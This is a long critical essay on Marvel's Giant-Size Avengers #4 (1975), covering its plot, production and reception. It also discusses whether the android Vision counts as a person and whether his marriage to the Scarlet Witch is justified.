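# Giant-Size Avengers #4 (1975): the marriage of the Vision and the Scarlet Witch

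## The comic, its story and how it was made

*Giant-Size Avengers* #4 is a superhero comic that Marvel Comics put on sale in February 1975 with a June cover date. Steve Englehart wrote it, Don Heck pencilled it and John Tartaglione inked it. Marvel's *Giant-Size* books were fifty-cent quarterlies that usually contained one long new story followed by one or two reprints. This issue concluded a plot that Englehart had been running in the monthly *Avengers* since the previous August. The story ends with the marriage of two couples, in which one groom is an android, an artificial being in human form, and the other is an intelligent plant that has taken the shape of a dead man.

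Some articles, including The Ringer's *Vision and Scarlet Witch Were Never Comics’ Biggest Couple*, date the issue to 1974. The mistake may come from the series name, which Marvel's catalogue lists with the year the series began. The catalogue page, *Giant-Size Avengers (1974) #4*, dates the issue itself to June 1975.

### The Vision and Wanda Maximoff

Roy Thomas, who wrote *Avengers* before Englehart, created the Vision with the artist John Buscema in 1968. Thomas had wanted to bring back a 1940s hero of that name. According to an interview quoted in The Beat's *The Vision Turns 50 but Can We Solve His Mysterious Origin*, his editor, Stan Lee, told him to "just do an android", and Thomas never asked why. Thomas gave the new android the old hero's name and much of his look. In the comics, a villainous robot, Ultron, builds the Vision to destroy the Avengers, but the Vision changes sides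 and joins them. Marvel calls him a "synthezoid", an android whose organs are synthetic copies of human ones. His mind is based on the recorded brain patterns of a man named Simon Williams. He can make his body as hard as diamond or so thin that things pass through it, and he runs on sunlight absorbed through a jewel in his forehead.

Wanda Maximoff, the Scarlet Witch, first appeared four years before the Vision. Stan Lee and Jack Kirby introduced her as a villain in *X-Men* #4 (March 1964), and she reformed and joined the Avengers in 1965. She is a mutant, which in Marvel's comics means a human born with a power. Her power is the "hex", which makes unlikely things happen to its target.

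The romance between the Vision and Wanda grew out of a shortage of major characters in *Avengers*. Lee kept taking Captain America, Iron Man and Thor out of the team, and Thomas complained that this left him with "a bunch of losers". Eliot Borenstein, a scholar at New York University, explains in *Kang Is a Strange Loop* that a hero with his own title could hardly change in *Avengers*, because that other title governed his life, whereas the Vision and Wanda were "entirely fair game". Readers, he writes, would "come for Iron Man, but stay for the Vision". Thomas gave much the same account to the magazine *Back Issue*, in remarks that The Ringer reprints. He wanted a romance to help the characters develop, and he paired the Vision and Wanda "for just such practical considerations", since both appeared only in *Avengers*. He also thought the romance would help a story he was already telling,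 about the Vision's attempts to become human.

When Englehart took over in August 1972, the Vision had only recently realised that he loved Wanda, as Alan Stewart recounts in *Avengers #105 (November, 1972)* (2022). The Vision had also just turned down a bargain from a villain called the Grim Reaper, who offered him the human body of the dead Simon Williams. When the blog Unearthly Visions asked Englehart in 2016 whether he had planned where the romance would go, he answered, "Totally organic." He had inherited the idea and developed it until "an actual marriage seemed especially fitting". In the 1970s, he told Marvel's fan magazine *FOOM* that he married them off because "they're real good for each other".

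### The Celestial Madonna saga

The story that ends in their wedding is mostly about Mantis, a martial artist who grew up among priests in Vietnam and worked in a Saigon bar. Englehart brought her into the series in #112. She arrives with her lover, the Swordsman, a villain trying to reform. Englehart at first wanted her only to seduce the male Avengers and cause trouble among them, as Zach Rabiroff relates in ComicsXF's *Mantis’ Fraught History This Week on Marvel Now! (And Then)* (2020). Her role grew, and in *The Avengers III*, on his website, Englehart counts nineteen issues from her first appearance to her wedding and believes that no other character has had so detailed an origin.

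The saga proper starts in *Avengers* #129, when Kang the Conqueror, a time-travelling warlord from the far future, attacks the team's mansion in New York. He knows from a new star above the house that one of the women inside is the Celestial Madonna, who will bear a cosmic saviour, and he means to be the father. The candidates are Mantis, Wanda and Agatha Harkness, an elderly witch who has just begun teaching Wanda. The household is already unhappy. Wanda's lessons keep her away from the Vision, and the two are quarrelling. Mantis leaves the Swordsman and pursues the Vision, who politely refuses her. In *Giant-Size Avengers* #2, the Swordsman dies saving Mantis from Kang, still thinking himself a failure.

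Kang's future self, Immortus, opposes him. Immortus rules a timeless realm called Limbo, is wiser than Kang and has no interest in conquest. Kang hates the prospect of becoming him. Borenstein sees Kang as the exact opposite of Wanda, the Vision and Mantis, who are all moving forward while Kang "merely wants to win".

After the Avengers beat Kang in *Giant-Size* #3, Immortus rewards them by sending the Vision and Mantis on separate journeys through time to learn where they came from. The Vision finds out that Ultron made him from the body of the original Human Torch, an android hero of 1939. Mantis's journey begins on the planet Hala, which the warlike Kree once shared with the Cotati, a race of peaceful, telepathic plants. The Kree slaughtered most of the Cotati. A small sect of Kree pacifists carried the survivors across the galaxy, and the priests who raised Mantis belong to that sect.

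### What happens in the issue

Issue #4 cuts back and forth between a cavern deep in the Earth and a temple in Saigon. In *Giant-Size Avengers #4*, Peron sets out the whole plot in order, which helps because many readers have had trouble following it.

The other Avengers are waiting in Saigon for the Vision to arrive from his journey through time, but he comes out in the wrong place. In the darkness he hears a woman's scream in his mind and follows a tunnel to a cavern full of fire. There Dormammu, a demonic tyrant who normally fights Marvel's magician Doctor Strange, is holding Wanda prisoner, with his sister Umar beside him. He wants revenge because Wanda's hex once helped to defeat him. He has also captured Mother Earth, who is a character in the story, and plans to use her to regain his full strength. Englehart was also writing *Doctor Strange*, and he gives his reason for crossing this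 part of the plot over with that series as "why the heck not?" in his notes.

In Saigon, a glowing green figure who looks like the dead Swordsman spends a good part of the issue explaining Mantis's life to her. The priests trained her to be a perfect human being. When she turned eighteen, they wiped her memory and sent her into the city to learn what people are like. They also had a reserve, Moondragon, an Earth woman whom a related order had raised on Titan. Immortus grows worried about the Vision and leaves to look for him, and the Avengers discover that Kang is nearby.

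Dormammu offers to let the Vision live if he gives Wanda up. The Vision refuses. Demons spew burning liquid at him, and he reasons that if his body was once the Human Torch's, it ought to be able to absorb flame as the Torch did. It can. So Dormammu sends Wanda, who is under his spell, to kill him. She attacks with lava, and he turns diamond-hard; she throws a boulder, and it goes through him; then she orders the jewel in his forehead to empty itself, and he has no power left. What breaks the spell is his telling her that he loves her. Dormammu weakens, Agatha Harkness gets into the fight, and he surrenders with a promise to Wanda that he will stop terrorising the Earth. (He finds a loophole in it almost at once.)

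Meanwhile, Thor, Hawkeye and Iron Man have each beaten a Kang. Thor works out that all three are the same man, who has come to this moment from three different points in his life. The green figure in the Swordsman's form now reveals that he is the mind of the eldest Cotati, a tree on the temple grounds. Mantis is to have a child with him who will be both human and plant. She cannot believe it until she puts her forehead to the bark and the tree's mind meets hers.

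Back in New York, Harkness tells Wanda that her training is over and leaves the couple alone. The Vision proposes, and Wanda accepts.

A fourth Kang then swoops down on Saigon in his time-ship and carries Mantis off. Immortus, who has returned with the Vision, Wanda and Harkness, opens a large box he brought in the previous issue, and Mantis is inside it. Kang has instead abducted a Space Phantom, a shape-changer from Limbo. Immortus, an older version of the Kang who has spent half a year trying to marry Mantis, then marries both couples. Later comics would reveal that he had his own reasons for doing so. The Avengers make Mantis a full member. She and her husband turn into energy and leave for the stars, and the Vision and Wanda go on their honeymoon.

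### New artists for the last chapter

Sal Buscema and Joe Staton had drawn every monthly chapter of the saga up to #134, and Dave Cockrum had pencilled both earlier *Giant-Size* chapters. None of them worked on the two-part ending. George Tuska and Frank Chiaramonte drew #135, and Heck and Tartaglione drew the finale, apparently at short notice. Heck had been the series' second regular artist and had drawn more than forty *Avengers* stories, including Mantis's first appearance, but he did not know the plot.

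That mattered because of how Marvel made comics. The writer supplied a synopsis, the artist broke it down into pages and panels, and the writer then wrote the words to fit whatever space was left. In a 2014 introduction that Stewart quotes in *Giant-Size Avengers #4 (Jun., 1975)* (2025), Englehart expressed admiration for both artists but called it "hair-raising" to give so dense a story to anyone unfamiliar with it. Tuska used fewer panels than usual, which left less room for information, while Heck used more. Englehart recalled that "everything had to be adjusted on the fly."

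Englehart had corrected an artist before, when he had more time. He thought Cockrum had made the wrong storytelling choices in *Giant-Size* #2, so he had the pages cut up and the panels rearranged, according to Stewart's *Giant-Size Avengers #2 (November, 1974)*. Cockrum resented it. But Kurt Busiek, who later wrote *Avengers*, has called that issue the best single one in the series, and nobody seems to have said the same of #4. The saga had been straining Englehart for a while by then, and Thomas had scripted *Avengers* #132 and *Giant-Size* #3 from Englehart's plots so that Englehart could get ahead.

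Stewart points to particular scenes that suffered. He suspects that Heck gave the fights too few panels and the green Swordsman's explanations too many, so Englehart had to find something to fill them. Iron Man beats his Kang off the page and mentions it afterwards. Harkness vanishes for most of the Dormammu story, then returns without explaining where she has been. Immortus's box does not look like the one he carried in #135. Englehart surely caused some of the crowding himself by putting Moondragon's candidacy and a *Doctor Strange* crossover into a chapter that needed neither.

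### What critics have made of it

In *The Wedding Issue*, a series of conversations about superhero marriages, Kayleigh Hearn and Rebecca Henely criticize the comic harshly. Hearn thinks the wedding "feels like an afterthought rather than a climax" and describes characters about to be crushed by their own word balloons. Henely calls the story a mess of infodumps, says drunken Las Vegas weddings get more build-up, and thinks the couple deserved half the issue. Hearn does enjoy one line for being so bad, when the green Swordsman loses patience with his bride and says, "Woman, have you not seen that you are to marry that tree?"

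The complaint is fair about the ceremony, which Englehart kept very brief. Marvel's current synopsis of the issue covers the rescue from Dormammu but never mentions a wedding, and Englehart's own notes on the run begin with Mantis and introduce the courtship of the Vision and Wanda with the words "in addition". The complaint is less fair about the romance. Everything in the cavern is about whether the two will stand by each other, and the proposal follows directly from it, giving their courtship a proper ending.

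Few people defend the drawing. The Slings and Arrows' *Avengers*, a review of the collected edition, calls the finale "wretchedly drawn", though it says the saga's ambition far outweighs its faults. Henely disagrees a little. She likes how Heck handled Thor's and Hawkeye's fights with Kang, which are among the scenes Stewart thought cramped.

Stewart first read the issue as a teenager in 1975, and he is sure that the story, if not the art, left him almost completely satisfied. Fifty years later he still admires the saga for what it added to the history of Marvel's universe, for the death of the Swordsman, and for how it followed up old hints about the Vision's origin. He also values Mantis, who until the last few chapters was one of the most competent and confident women in Marvel's comics.

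Stewart's main reservation is what the ending does to Mantis. The priests shaped her whole childhood to produce a mate for one of their trees, then took away her memory at eighteen and left her in a place where men were more than likely to exploit her. This brings the word "grooming" to Stewart's mind. He can accept the outcome only by taking her enlightenment at the tree and her love for the Cotati as real, and he understands readers who won't. Rabiroff, at ComicsXF, interprets the intention more kindly. The priests preferred Mantis to the more cerebral Moondragon because Mantis had an earthy connection to other people, so Englehart may have been trying to turn her sexuality into a strength. But Rabiroff doubts that a woman trained since childhood for one marriage can be said to choose it. Pairing the weddings makes this harder to overlook, because the Scarlet Witch has just heard a proposal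 that she was free to turn down.

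## Is the Vision a person? The reasons the comics gave

The Vision's proposal assumes that there is someone there to make it, and for most of his seven years in print he had doubted that himself. Roy Thomas and then Steve Englehart gave readers four reasons to disagree with him, scattered over many issues:

1. He differs from a human being only in his materials.
2. He feels.
3. He chooses, since he turned against the robot who built him.
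4. The Avengers accept him as one of their own.

The Avengers' vote to accept the Vision shows how others treat him, but it bears only indirectly on what he is, because they could welcome a machine out of kindness or turn a person away out of prejudice. His materials, feelings and choices are facts about the Vision himself.

The characters nearly always ask whether the Vision is "human", which confuses being human with being a person. Thor is a god and Mantis's bridegroom is a tree, and nobody doubts that either is a person. *Do Androids Dream?* (Hubbard 2011), a law-review article, offers a clearer test for an artefact that asks to be treated as a person instead of as property. Hubbard would grant it legal personhood if it can deal with its surroundings and manage complex thought and communication, if it has a sense of self and cares about its own plan for its life, and if it can live in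 a community with other persons on terms of at least mutual self-interest. None of this requires flesh or the ability to cry. Acceptance by others is a small part of the evidence, because the Vision's years with the Avengers show that he can live in a community. The requirement that he have his own plan for his life is harder to meet, since Ultron supplied him with one.

### Human organs in synthetic material

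Hank Pym, the scientist among the Avengers, examines the Vision in *Avengers* #57 (October 1968) and calls him "every inch a human being", except that all his organs are made of synthetic materials. Karen and Sharon (2009), who blog about old superhero comics, quote the line and advise readers to keep it in mind. In #58 Pym tells the Vision himself that he is "basically human in every way" apart from his synthetic parts. The Vision finds this less comforting than Pym intends. "I wonder," he thinks, "is it possible to be 'basically human'?"

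Pym's claim means little unless the synthetic organs work as human ones do. Thomas had pictured them that way, as synthetic flesh, blood and bone, according to a 1999 recollection that Stewart quotes in *Avengers #93 (November, 1971)*. But in that issue the artist Neal Adams sent Pym, shrunk to the size of an ant, through the Vision's body and drew the inside of a robot. Thomas had given Adams a free hand and "didn't want to quibble".

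Pym's premise only removes an objection to the Vision being a person. When the Grim Reaper makes his offer in 1972, he has the body of Simon Williams preserved in a tube. The body has all of a man's natural organs, but as far as anyone then knows, there is no longer a person in it. So human organs are not enough to make a person, and it would take a further argument to show that a machine can't be one.

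### Tears, and the song of Lorelei

In #58 the Vision recovers his suppressed memories of Ultron and learns where his mind came from. According to Peron's *Avengers #58*, he decides that he is a mockery of human life. The Avengers vote him in anyway. He accepts coolly, then excuses himself and weeps in the next room. Pym says the words over the famous last page, "even an android can cry", while talking to the others next door. In *(Behold?) The Vision's Penis*, an essay on the character's masculinity, Peppard writes that the Avengers let him cry in private but know he is doing it, because most of them have cried themselves. She also quotes the critic Tim Nelson, who says the story presents the tears as "proof of humanity and authenticity".

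The Vision's tears are decent evidence that he is a person, though not proof. He keeps his composure in company and cries when he is alone, whereas an impostor who wanted the Avengers' trust would cry in front of them.

Englehart's first issue, #105, gave the Vision a reason to distrust his own feelings. According to the fan-written profile *Vision*, the Avengers fight Lorelei, whose singing fills males with love and adoration and leaves them helpless. The Vision feels nothing, so he can save his teammates. Afterwards he goes completely still, and when Wanda begs him to explain, he tells her that "only humans may be affected by... love".

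The Vision seems to reason that because Lorelei's song makes men love and did not make him love, he can't love. This is a bad argument, because the song works only on males. Women are also immune, and nobody concludes that they can't love. He has also been miserable over Wanda for months, which ought to count for more than his immunity to one song. His immunity shows only that Lorelei can't control him. Englehart returned to the episode in #109, and by then, as Stewart notes in *Avengers #105 (November, 1972)*, the immunity no longer stopped the Vision from considering himself a true human being.

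### Whose choice was it?

Ultron does not give the Vision a name. *The Vision* (Karen, Doug and Sharon, 2009) describes Ultron's attitude in the 1968 version as that of a master to a slave, with none of the fatherly feeling that later writers added. When Ultron orders him to kill the Avengers, the Vision resists briefly, then sets off to do it. He changes sides during #57, acting against the purpose Ultron built him for, which looks like a choice of his own.

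But the choice might have been Simon Williams's. Stewart recounts Williams's history in *Avengers #58 (November, 1968)* (2018). In a 1964 comic, the villain Baron Zemo gives Williams superhuman strength that will kill him unless he gets an antidote within a week, and sends him to betray the Avengers as Wonder Man. Williams leads them into a trap, then relents and dies helping them. Pym and Iron Man save a recording of his brain patterns, which Ultron later uses for the Vision. Williams and the Vision thus have the same brain patterns, and each has a change of heart after a villain sends him against the Avengers. Peppard credits the patterns with both the Vision's emotions and his ability to resist Ultron.

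How worrying this is depends on what a brain pattern is, and the comics of the time are vague about it. Doug, one of the three bloggers, asks what the term means, since the Vision never had Simon's memories or personality. Sharon guesses that Thomas meant a human mind in general, without Simon's particular traits. (Kurt Busiek later wrote a scene where the Vision and Simon discover they both love the comic strip *Pogo*, so he evidently thought some of Simon's tastes had come through.) If Sharon is right, the worry mostly disappears, because the Vision received an ability to choose and then used it. Even if he also got Simon's conscience, he could still make his own decisions, just as people do with temperaments they get from their parents.

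Ultron's continuing hold on him is a more serious problem. In #66 the Vision goes to Simon's grave, wonders again whether he is human, and hears a voice in his head telling him what to do next. Peron relates that, back at the mansion, Pym wonders whether the team can trust an android they know so little about. According to Key Collector Comics' summary of a 1985 story, Ultron had put a crystal in the Vision's brain that governed his memory and emotions and let outsiders take control of him. Some of what he did was therefore not his own doing. But Marvel's villains often take over human minds. Lorelei does it to half the team in #105, and Dormammu does it to Wanda in the wedding issue. The other characters still regard these victims as people, even though they lose control of their actions for a while.

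### The Avengers' vote and the Grim Reaper's offer

When the Avengers admit the Vision, they tell him that they judge humanity by deeds, not composition. This sensible rule makes their vote depend on his choices. Thomas has named Otto Binder's stories about Adam Link as an influence. Adam Link, a robot who first appeared in 1939, wants people to treat him like an ordinary man. Most of the Vision's teammates treat him this way, but he remains unsure whether he is a person.

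In *Avengers* #102 (August 1972), the Vision is still unsure whether he is a person after almost four years on the team. He declines to talk Wanda out of walking in Central Park at night because he believes an android has no business meddling in human affairs. Thor replies that the Vision is human in every way except his body. Within the hour, a Sentinel, a mutant-hunting robot, seizes Wanda. When the Vision urges her brother Quicksilver to combine powers with him, Quicksilver tells him that blood is thicker than plastic.

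The Grim Reaper made his offer earlier the same evening. The fan summary *Avengers (1st series) #102* gives the conversation almost line by line. The Reaper is Simon Williams's brother, and he calls the Vision "brother" too, because the Vision has Simon's brain patterns. He offers to move the Vision's mind into Simon's body if the Vision stands aside while the Reaper kills the Avengers. The Vision tries to remember what it was like to be human and cannot. He then thinks of Wanda and refuses.

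In making his offer, the Reaper assumes that the Vision's mind already makes him Simon, or near enough, and that he needs only a human body to be human. The Vision can't remember anything, which counts against the claim about his mind, but the claim about his body still tempts him. As he broods in #107, the captions repeat Pym's line and include the question of whether someone who "borders on humanity" would not long to cross the border, "even if one must smuggle oneself across". The Reaper then changes his offer to Captain America's body, as Peron explains in *Avengers #107*, and this time the Vision says only "yes".

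It is a trick. Peron reports in *Avengers #108* that Captain America had signalled to the Vision from the shadows to play along. Later in the fight the Vision surprises everyone by shielding the Reaper from gunfire, so the word "brother" may have meant something to him after all.

Every time the Vision is offered a human body, accepting it would harm someone else. His refusals are good evidence of his loyalty, but they don't show whether he would accept a human body if nobody were harmed. Englehart left that question unanswered. At the end of #108, the Vision comforts Wanda and the two become a couple, while he still has the body that Ultron gave him.

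### The Human Torch's body

Adams had suggested in 1971 that Ultron built the Vision out of the original Human Torch, and Thomas left hints of it. In #102 the Sentinel scans the Vision and finds that he is three decades old, when he should be about four years old. Englehart used the idea in *Giant-Size Avengers* #3, where Kang gathers a legion of fighters from the past in Limbo. *Giant-Size Avengers #3 (February, 1975)* (2024) describes Kang sending two of them, the Torch and Wonder Man, to fight the Vision, whose body came from the first and mind from the second. The Vision is dying of his wounds when the Torch saves him and discovers in the process that the Vision's insides are identical to his own.

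In the time journey of #133-135, a talking staff lent by Immortus shows the Vision the rest of the history of Professor Horton's android. The android spends time trapped in cement and under water, becomes a hero, vanishes in 1949 and comes back in the 1950s. By 1955 radiation has made his flame dangerous, and he burns himself out over a desert. A villain called the Mad Thinker digs him up and briefly revives him. Ultron finds the body in 1967. He can handle wires and components but not artificial flesh, so in 1968 he forces Horton to do the work. Horton revives the android and deliberately leaves his memory unchanged. "I love him!" he tells Ultron, and he dies for it. Ultron erases the android's memories and installs Simon's patterns only after the android turns on him and loses.

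This helps answer the worry about Simon, because the android rebels against Ultron before he has any of Simon's mind, and again after Ultron has replaced his earlier mind with Simon's.

The Vision is overjoyed. He declares that he now knows he has a heritage and "did not spring full-blown from Ultron's brow". In *Re: Vision*, Borenstein asks why old facts should matter so much to the Vision's sense of being a person. He notes that the Vision started out as an adult with "no past, only a future", and compares him to an adopted child who grows up and at last learns the story of their biological parents. For Borenstein, access to the facts matters in itself, whatever they turn out to be.

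The comparison works because everything the Vision had known about his beginnings was part of Ultron's plan to kill the Avengers. If that was the whole story, he was a weapon that had gone wrong. Now he learns that his body had a life before Ultron used it, and that Horton, who made it, loved it. He was still manufactured, since Horton manufactured the Torch, but he can stop believing that he was *merely* manufactured.

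Borenstein goes further and argues that the Vision's messy family, with its two makers and borrowed brain patterns, is evidence of his "essential humanity". That seems doubtful, because Ultron's relationship with Pym, the maker he hates as a father, is at least as messy, and few readers take it as a sign of Ultron's humanity. A past can be important to a person without being what makes him a person, so the Vision could still be one after John Byrne took the Torch's past away from him and before other writers gave it back.

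### Can he inherit the Torch's life?

The Vision also claims to have been "one of the greatest heroes the world has ever seen", which is a bolder claim than having a heritage. Stewart observes in *Giant-Size Avengers #4 (Jun., 1975)* that Englehart locates personal identity in the body, whereas superhero and fantasy stories usually place the true self in the mind. Wanda's view is more conventional: "Love is for souls, not bodies." Stewart points out that the Vision takes the Torch's history as his own even though he has a completely different personality.

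Stewart's other example is the Swordsman, whose dead body the eldest Cotati raises and uses as his own. Stewart thinks Englehart meant this as a happy ending of sorts for the Swordsman, but it is hard to see how, since the bridegroom has the Cotati's mind, Mantis knows she is marrying the Cotati, and the Swordsman never comes back. In this case identity goes with the mind. By the same rule, the Torch died when Ultron wiped his memory, and the Vision is somebody new in the Torch's body.

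Englehart could reply that the cases differ. The Cotati already had a past, because he had lived a long time as a tree before he borrowed a human shape. The Vision's mind had no past except Simon's, which he can't remember, so he has no other history that would conflict with the Torch's. This helps explain why he wants the Torch's past, but it doesn't show that the past is his.

Mantis is a better comparison. She had also lost her memories, yet when she hears about her childhood, nobody doubts that it was hers. So losing memories alone need not end a person's claim to an earlier life. But the Vision lost his personality as well as his memories, and Ultron replaced them with another man's brain patterns.

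The Vision does keep a little of the Torch besides the body. His unexplained claustrophobia and seizures turn out to go back to the Torch's time in the cement and under the water, so Ultron's wipe evidently missed something. Stewart writes in *Avengers #134 (April, 1975)* that the Vision did not remember the Torch's experiences until the staff showed them to him. It is unclear whether he remembers them even then. Stewart also likens these scenes to 3-D documentaries with talking sticks for narrators, and a person can watch a documentary about his own infancy without remembering it.

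"Heritage" is therefore the better of the Vision's two claims. A man can inherit his father's build, fears and good name without having done what his father did, and the Vision's relation to the Torch is roughly like that. A later comic, *Vision and the Scarlet Witch (1st series) #3*, treats the relation similarly. The Vision, dreaming in hospital, sees the Torch as a separate figure, along with his two "fathers", Horton and Ultron.

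## Can a human love an android? The story's answer and the readers'

Even if the Vision is a person, Wanda Maximoff might still be wrong to marry him. Several characters think so in the three years before the wedding, for different reasons. The Vision worries that he can't father children. Wanda's brother, Quicksilver, thinks the match is wrong whether or not it makes her happy. Some members of the public don't accept that either Wanda or the Vision is a person, and a few try to kill the Vision.

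### The Vision and children

In *Avengers* #99 (May 1972), two men decide Wanda's future without asking her. Hawkeye, the team's archer, tells her he has realised that he loves her and treats their wedding as settled. The Vision, whom she loves, decides that he and Wanda shouldn't be together. Peppard points out that the Vision cites his inability to have children as a reason, and that Wanda doesn't raise the matter. According to Stewart's *Avengers #99 (May, 1972)* (2022), she speaks in this issue for the first time about how deeply she feels for the Vision.

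He objects to marriage, not to love. Many men can't have children, and nobody thinks they can't love their wives or should stay single. It would matter a great deal if Wanda wanted children more than she wanted him, but only she could say so, and she accepts his proposal.

The fan magazine *FOOM* asked Englehart in the 1970s about the couple having children. The Ringer reprints his answer without the issue's number or date, but he speaks of the wedding as already written. He said that in his opinion the Vision "could not be a natural father". He had played with the idea but dropped it because he couldn't see how to explain it under the Comics Code, the industry's rules about what newsstand comics could show. He imagined the Vision dropping in at the local sperm bank to "pick up a liter of stuff". He was willing to say, "for the sake of Wanda", that the Vision was "physically functional".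 He explained the marriage by the couple's characters, describing Wanda as level-headed, warm and "very understanding with a guy like him".

Englehart's answer to *FOOM* is better than his answer a decade later, when he gave the couple twins. In *The Vision & the Scarlet Witch 1-12*, he calls a child "the next logical step" after the wedding and explains how they could conceive with "he's only an android, but she has magick". This solves the practical problem, but unlike his earlier answer, it accepts the Vision's old assumption that a marriage ought to lead to children.

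The wedding issue is oddly inconsistent about who can father a child. Mantis's bridegroom is a tree, and she is going to have his child, yet the reader has to accept that a synthezoid with copies of all the human organs can't be a father.

### Quicksilver's call

Quicksilver vanishes at the end of #104 and doesn't get in touch until #110, when he announces that he has fallen in love with Crystal and they plan to marry. Crystal is one of the Inhumans, a hidden people with powers of their own. Wanda is delighted and tells him that she and the Vision are in love too. He is furious. When she asks whether he cares about her happiness, he asks what happiness has to do with it. "There is a right and there is a wrong!" he shouts, and no sister of his may become involved with "a robot!" He forbids her to love "that thing" and cuts the connection. Matthew Teutsch quotes the scene in *The Avengers and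 Interracial Intimacy*, on his blog Interminable Rambling.

Quicksilver's only argument against the marriage is to call the Vision a "robot", and he never says whom the marriage would wrong. He has a point in principle, because a marriage can make both partners happy and still be wrong. But if a man deserts his children to marry, for example, it is easy to see that he wrongs the children.

Quicksilver could have made a better objection. If the Vision only behaves as though he loves Wanda, she may spend her life with something that feels nothing for her, and a brother would be right to worry about that. But that worry is about her happiness, which he has just called irrelevant. He also missed most of the evidence. In #108, while Quicksilver was away and Wanda was afraid he was dead, the Vision told her he could make no promises about her brother but could offer his shoulder. In #109 she called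 the Vision "the kindest, gentlest man in the entire blinking world". She may be biased, but she was judging him by what he did when she was miserable.

On the way to the next mission, Captain America tells the Scarlet Witch that she has done nothing wrong and that it is up to Quicksilver whether he goes on loving her. "You don't have to play by his rules," he adds. This is good advice, and it refutes the idea that a grown woman needs her brother's permission. But it doesn't show that Quicksilver is mistaken about the Vision, because Captain America gives no more of a reason for his view than Quicksilver gave for the opposite.

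The other Avengers mostly worry about how people will treat the couple. Iron Man thinks in #109 that society "isn't going to go for this once the news gets out". After the call, Thor compares the romance with his own failed love for Jane Foster, a mortal woman, and finds the parallel unpleasant. Iron Man reflects that he has loved many women but has never seen a love like this one. Their sympathy is some useful evidence because they live with the Vision and can see how he treats the Scarlet Witch. But Quicksilver lived with him too, and Captain America, remembering this with some alarm, wonders how the outside world will hurt the couple if a former housemate can talk like that.

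Quicksilver doesn't change his mind about the Vision before the wedding. In #127, published a few months earlier, he is about to marry Crystal and still calls the Vision "a machine". Stewart finds this grimly ironic in *Avengers #127 (September, 1974)* (2024), because people have discriminated against Quicksilver as a mutant for nearly his whole life.

### The Living Bombs

The public learns of the romance in #113 (July 1973). The Avengers are repairing the Statue of Liberty after a giant alien damaged it. Wanda stumbles, the Vision catches her, and they kiss in public for the first time. A disgusted bystander decides to tell the *Daily Bugle*, a New York newspaper hostile to superheroes. Soon reporters are outside the Avengers' mansion, and a man in the street tells an interviewer, "They aren't people!" Captain America opens a letter condemning the romance as ungodly and throws it into the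 fireplace.

In *Avengers #113*, Peron explains the reasoning of a group that calls itself the Living Bombs. Their leader fears that the romance is the start of a trend in which androids and robots will get the same rights as humans and then replace them. Seven people agree to die to stop this, taking Japan's kamikaze pilots as their model. Just after the Avengers have driven a gang of neo-Nazis out of the neighbourhood, one of the seven walks up to the Vision in a grateful crowd and blows herself up. He barely survives. The others die in their own explosions when they attack the building where Tony Stark, Thor's human alter ego Donald Blake and the Black Panther are operating on him.

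The man in the street and the leader seem to be the same man, since both have a red crew cut and an ugly checked jacket. If so, he contradicts himself. Stewart notices in *Avengers #113 (July, 1973)* that the leader later calls Wanda "a person", and suspects either sloppy scripting or an artist who drew three different men alike. The leader's objection that the Vision is unworthy of Wanda requires her to be a person. If neither of them were, their kiss would be nobody's business, and it would be hard to say what it degraded. But Wanda is a mutant, and a man so afraid of being replaced has little reason to take her side. One of Stewart's commenters says the leader needs "a fairly twisty argument" to explain why he cares whom a mutant loves.

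Another commenter, FredK, wrote in 2023 that the bombers have a better case than the issue suggests. He said that Ultron had been attacking people in their world since 1968, that AI was replacing office workers in ours, and that he would be "pretty sore" if his own child wanted to marry a robot. A third reader replied that the bombers weren't making any of these arguments. He compared them to the people who once opposed fluoridated water as a communist plot, an objection unrelated to any serious medical questions there may be about fluoride.

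The reply is fair, but FredK's point about Ultron needs a separate answer. The Vision turned against Ultron, so he is the one android whose view of Ultron everyone can check. A general fear of robots is no reason to think badly of the Vision, and even less a reason to forbid him to marry. Whether androids might someday crowd out humanity depends on how many androids people build and for what purpose, and the couple's kiss on a monument hardly affects either.

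Englehart doesn't have anyone say this. He makes the objectors murderers, which wins the reader's sympathy for the couple without answering the objection. The Black Panther calls their leader "the Vision's natural enemy", and Wanda ends the issue furious, warning that if she and the Vision have to face the world, it had better watch out. The fairest reply in the issue is a small gesture by one of the well-wishers, a woman who has baked the Vision a cake, as one would for a neighbour, even though he runs on sunlight.

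### "To blazes with rules"

In *Giant-Size Avengers* #4, the Vision uses Captain America's word when he proposes. He tells Wanda that she is the only woman for him and that he can make her happy. "Forget all the human rules," he says, "and please marry me." She answers, "To blazes with rules."

The Vision offers the Scarlet Witch happiness, which Quicksilver had dismissed, and his only other argument is that he wants nobody else. The proposal is hard to improve on, but it does not fully answer Quicksilver, because someone who thinks the match is wrong will not change his mind on hearing that the couple have decided to ignore him.

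The phrase "human rules" has some merit, though, because the people who object to the couple keep telling them that they are not human, or not people, and then expect them to keep the rules that humans made for one another. The Vision in effect takes them at their word. In Henely and Hearn's conversation about the issue, Hearn sees the appeal of the couple as "outsiders who found each other", and the proposal plays on this. But this is weak support for the argument. Wanda is human, and the Vision has spent years wanting people to count him as human too, so he can hardly claim that none of the rules apply.

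Wanda's other line, "Love is for souls, not bodies", is the closest the story comes to a principle. It doesn't answer Quicksilver, because he doesn't believe the Vision has a soul. To be persuaded of that, he would have to consider the Vision's feelings and choices, as Wanda has. The story states the principle but leaves readers to make the case that the Vision has a soul.

The principle is also too strong. Wanda's love for the Vision is partly physical. She leans on his shoulder and kisses him on the Statue of Liberty, and Englehart told *FOOM* that the Vision was physically functional for her sake. She needs only the more modest claim that a person can love a body without caring what it is made of. Nothing in the comics counts against that claim.

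The issue gives one direct demonstration of love, when the Vision's declaration of love breaks Dormammu's spell. The scene shows that Wanda loves him and that he will risk his life on her love. Readers have to judge from his behavior whether he loves her in the way that she loves him, as they would with any man in a comic.

### The couple as an interracial marriage

The United States Supreme Court struck down state bans on interracial marriage in *Loving v. Virginia* in June 1967, less than six years before the Living Bombs appeared on newsstands. Teutsch, who misdates the case to 1968, reads the romance as a commentary on how Americans still felt about such couples. He compares it with the kiss between Nichelle Nichols and William Shatner on *Star Trek*, Raquel Welch and Jim Brown's sex scene in the film *100 Rifles*, and the television comedy *All in the Family*, where Archie Bunker voiced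 fears that persisted after the ruling.

Much of the story fits a reading of the romance as a mixed marriage. A brother disowns his sister over the man she loves, a stranger writes that the match offends God, and sympathetic friends fear what people will do. In #107 a caption says that "society would disapprove". Thor thinks of Jane Foster as "a woman of another culture", a phrase that suits a mixed marriage better than a god's love for a mortal. Teutsch thinks Captain America's remark about rules echoes the rules that keep two lovers apart in Gaines's novel *The Autobiography of Miss Jane Pittman*.

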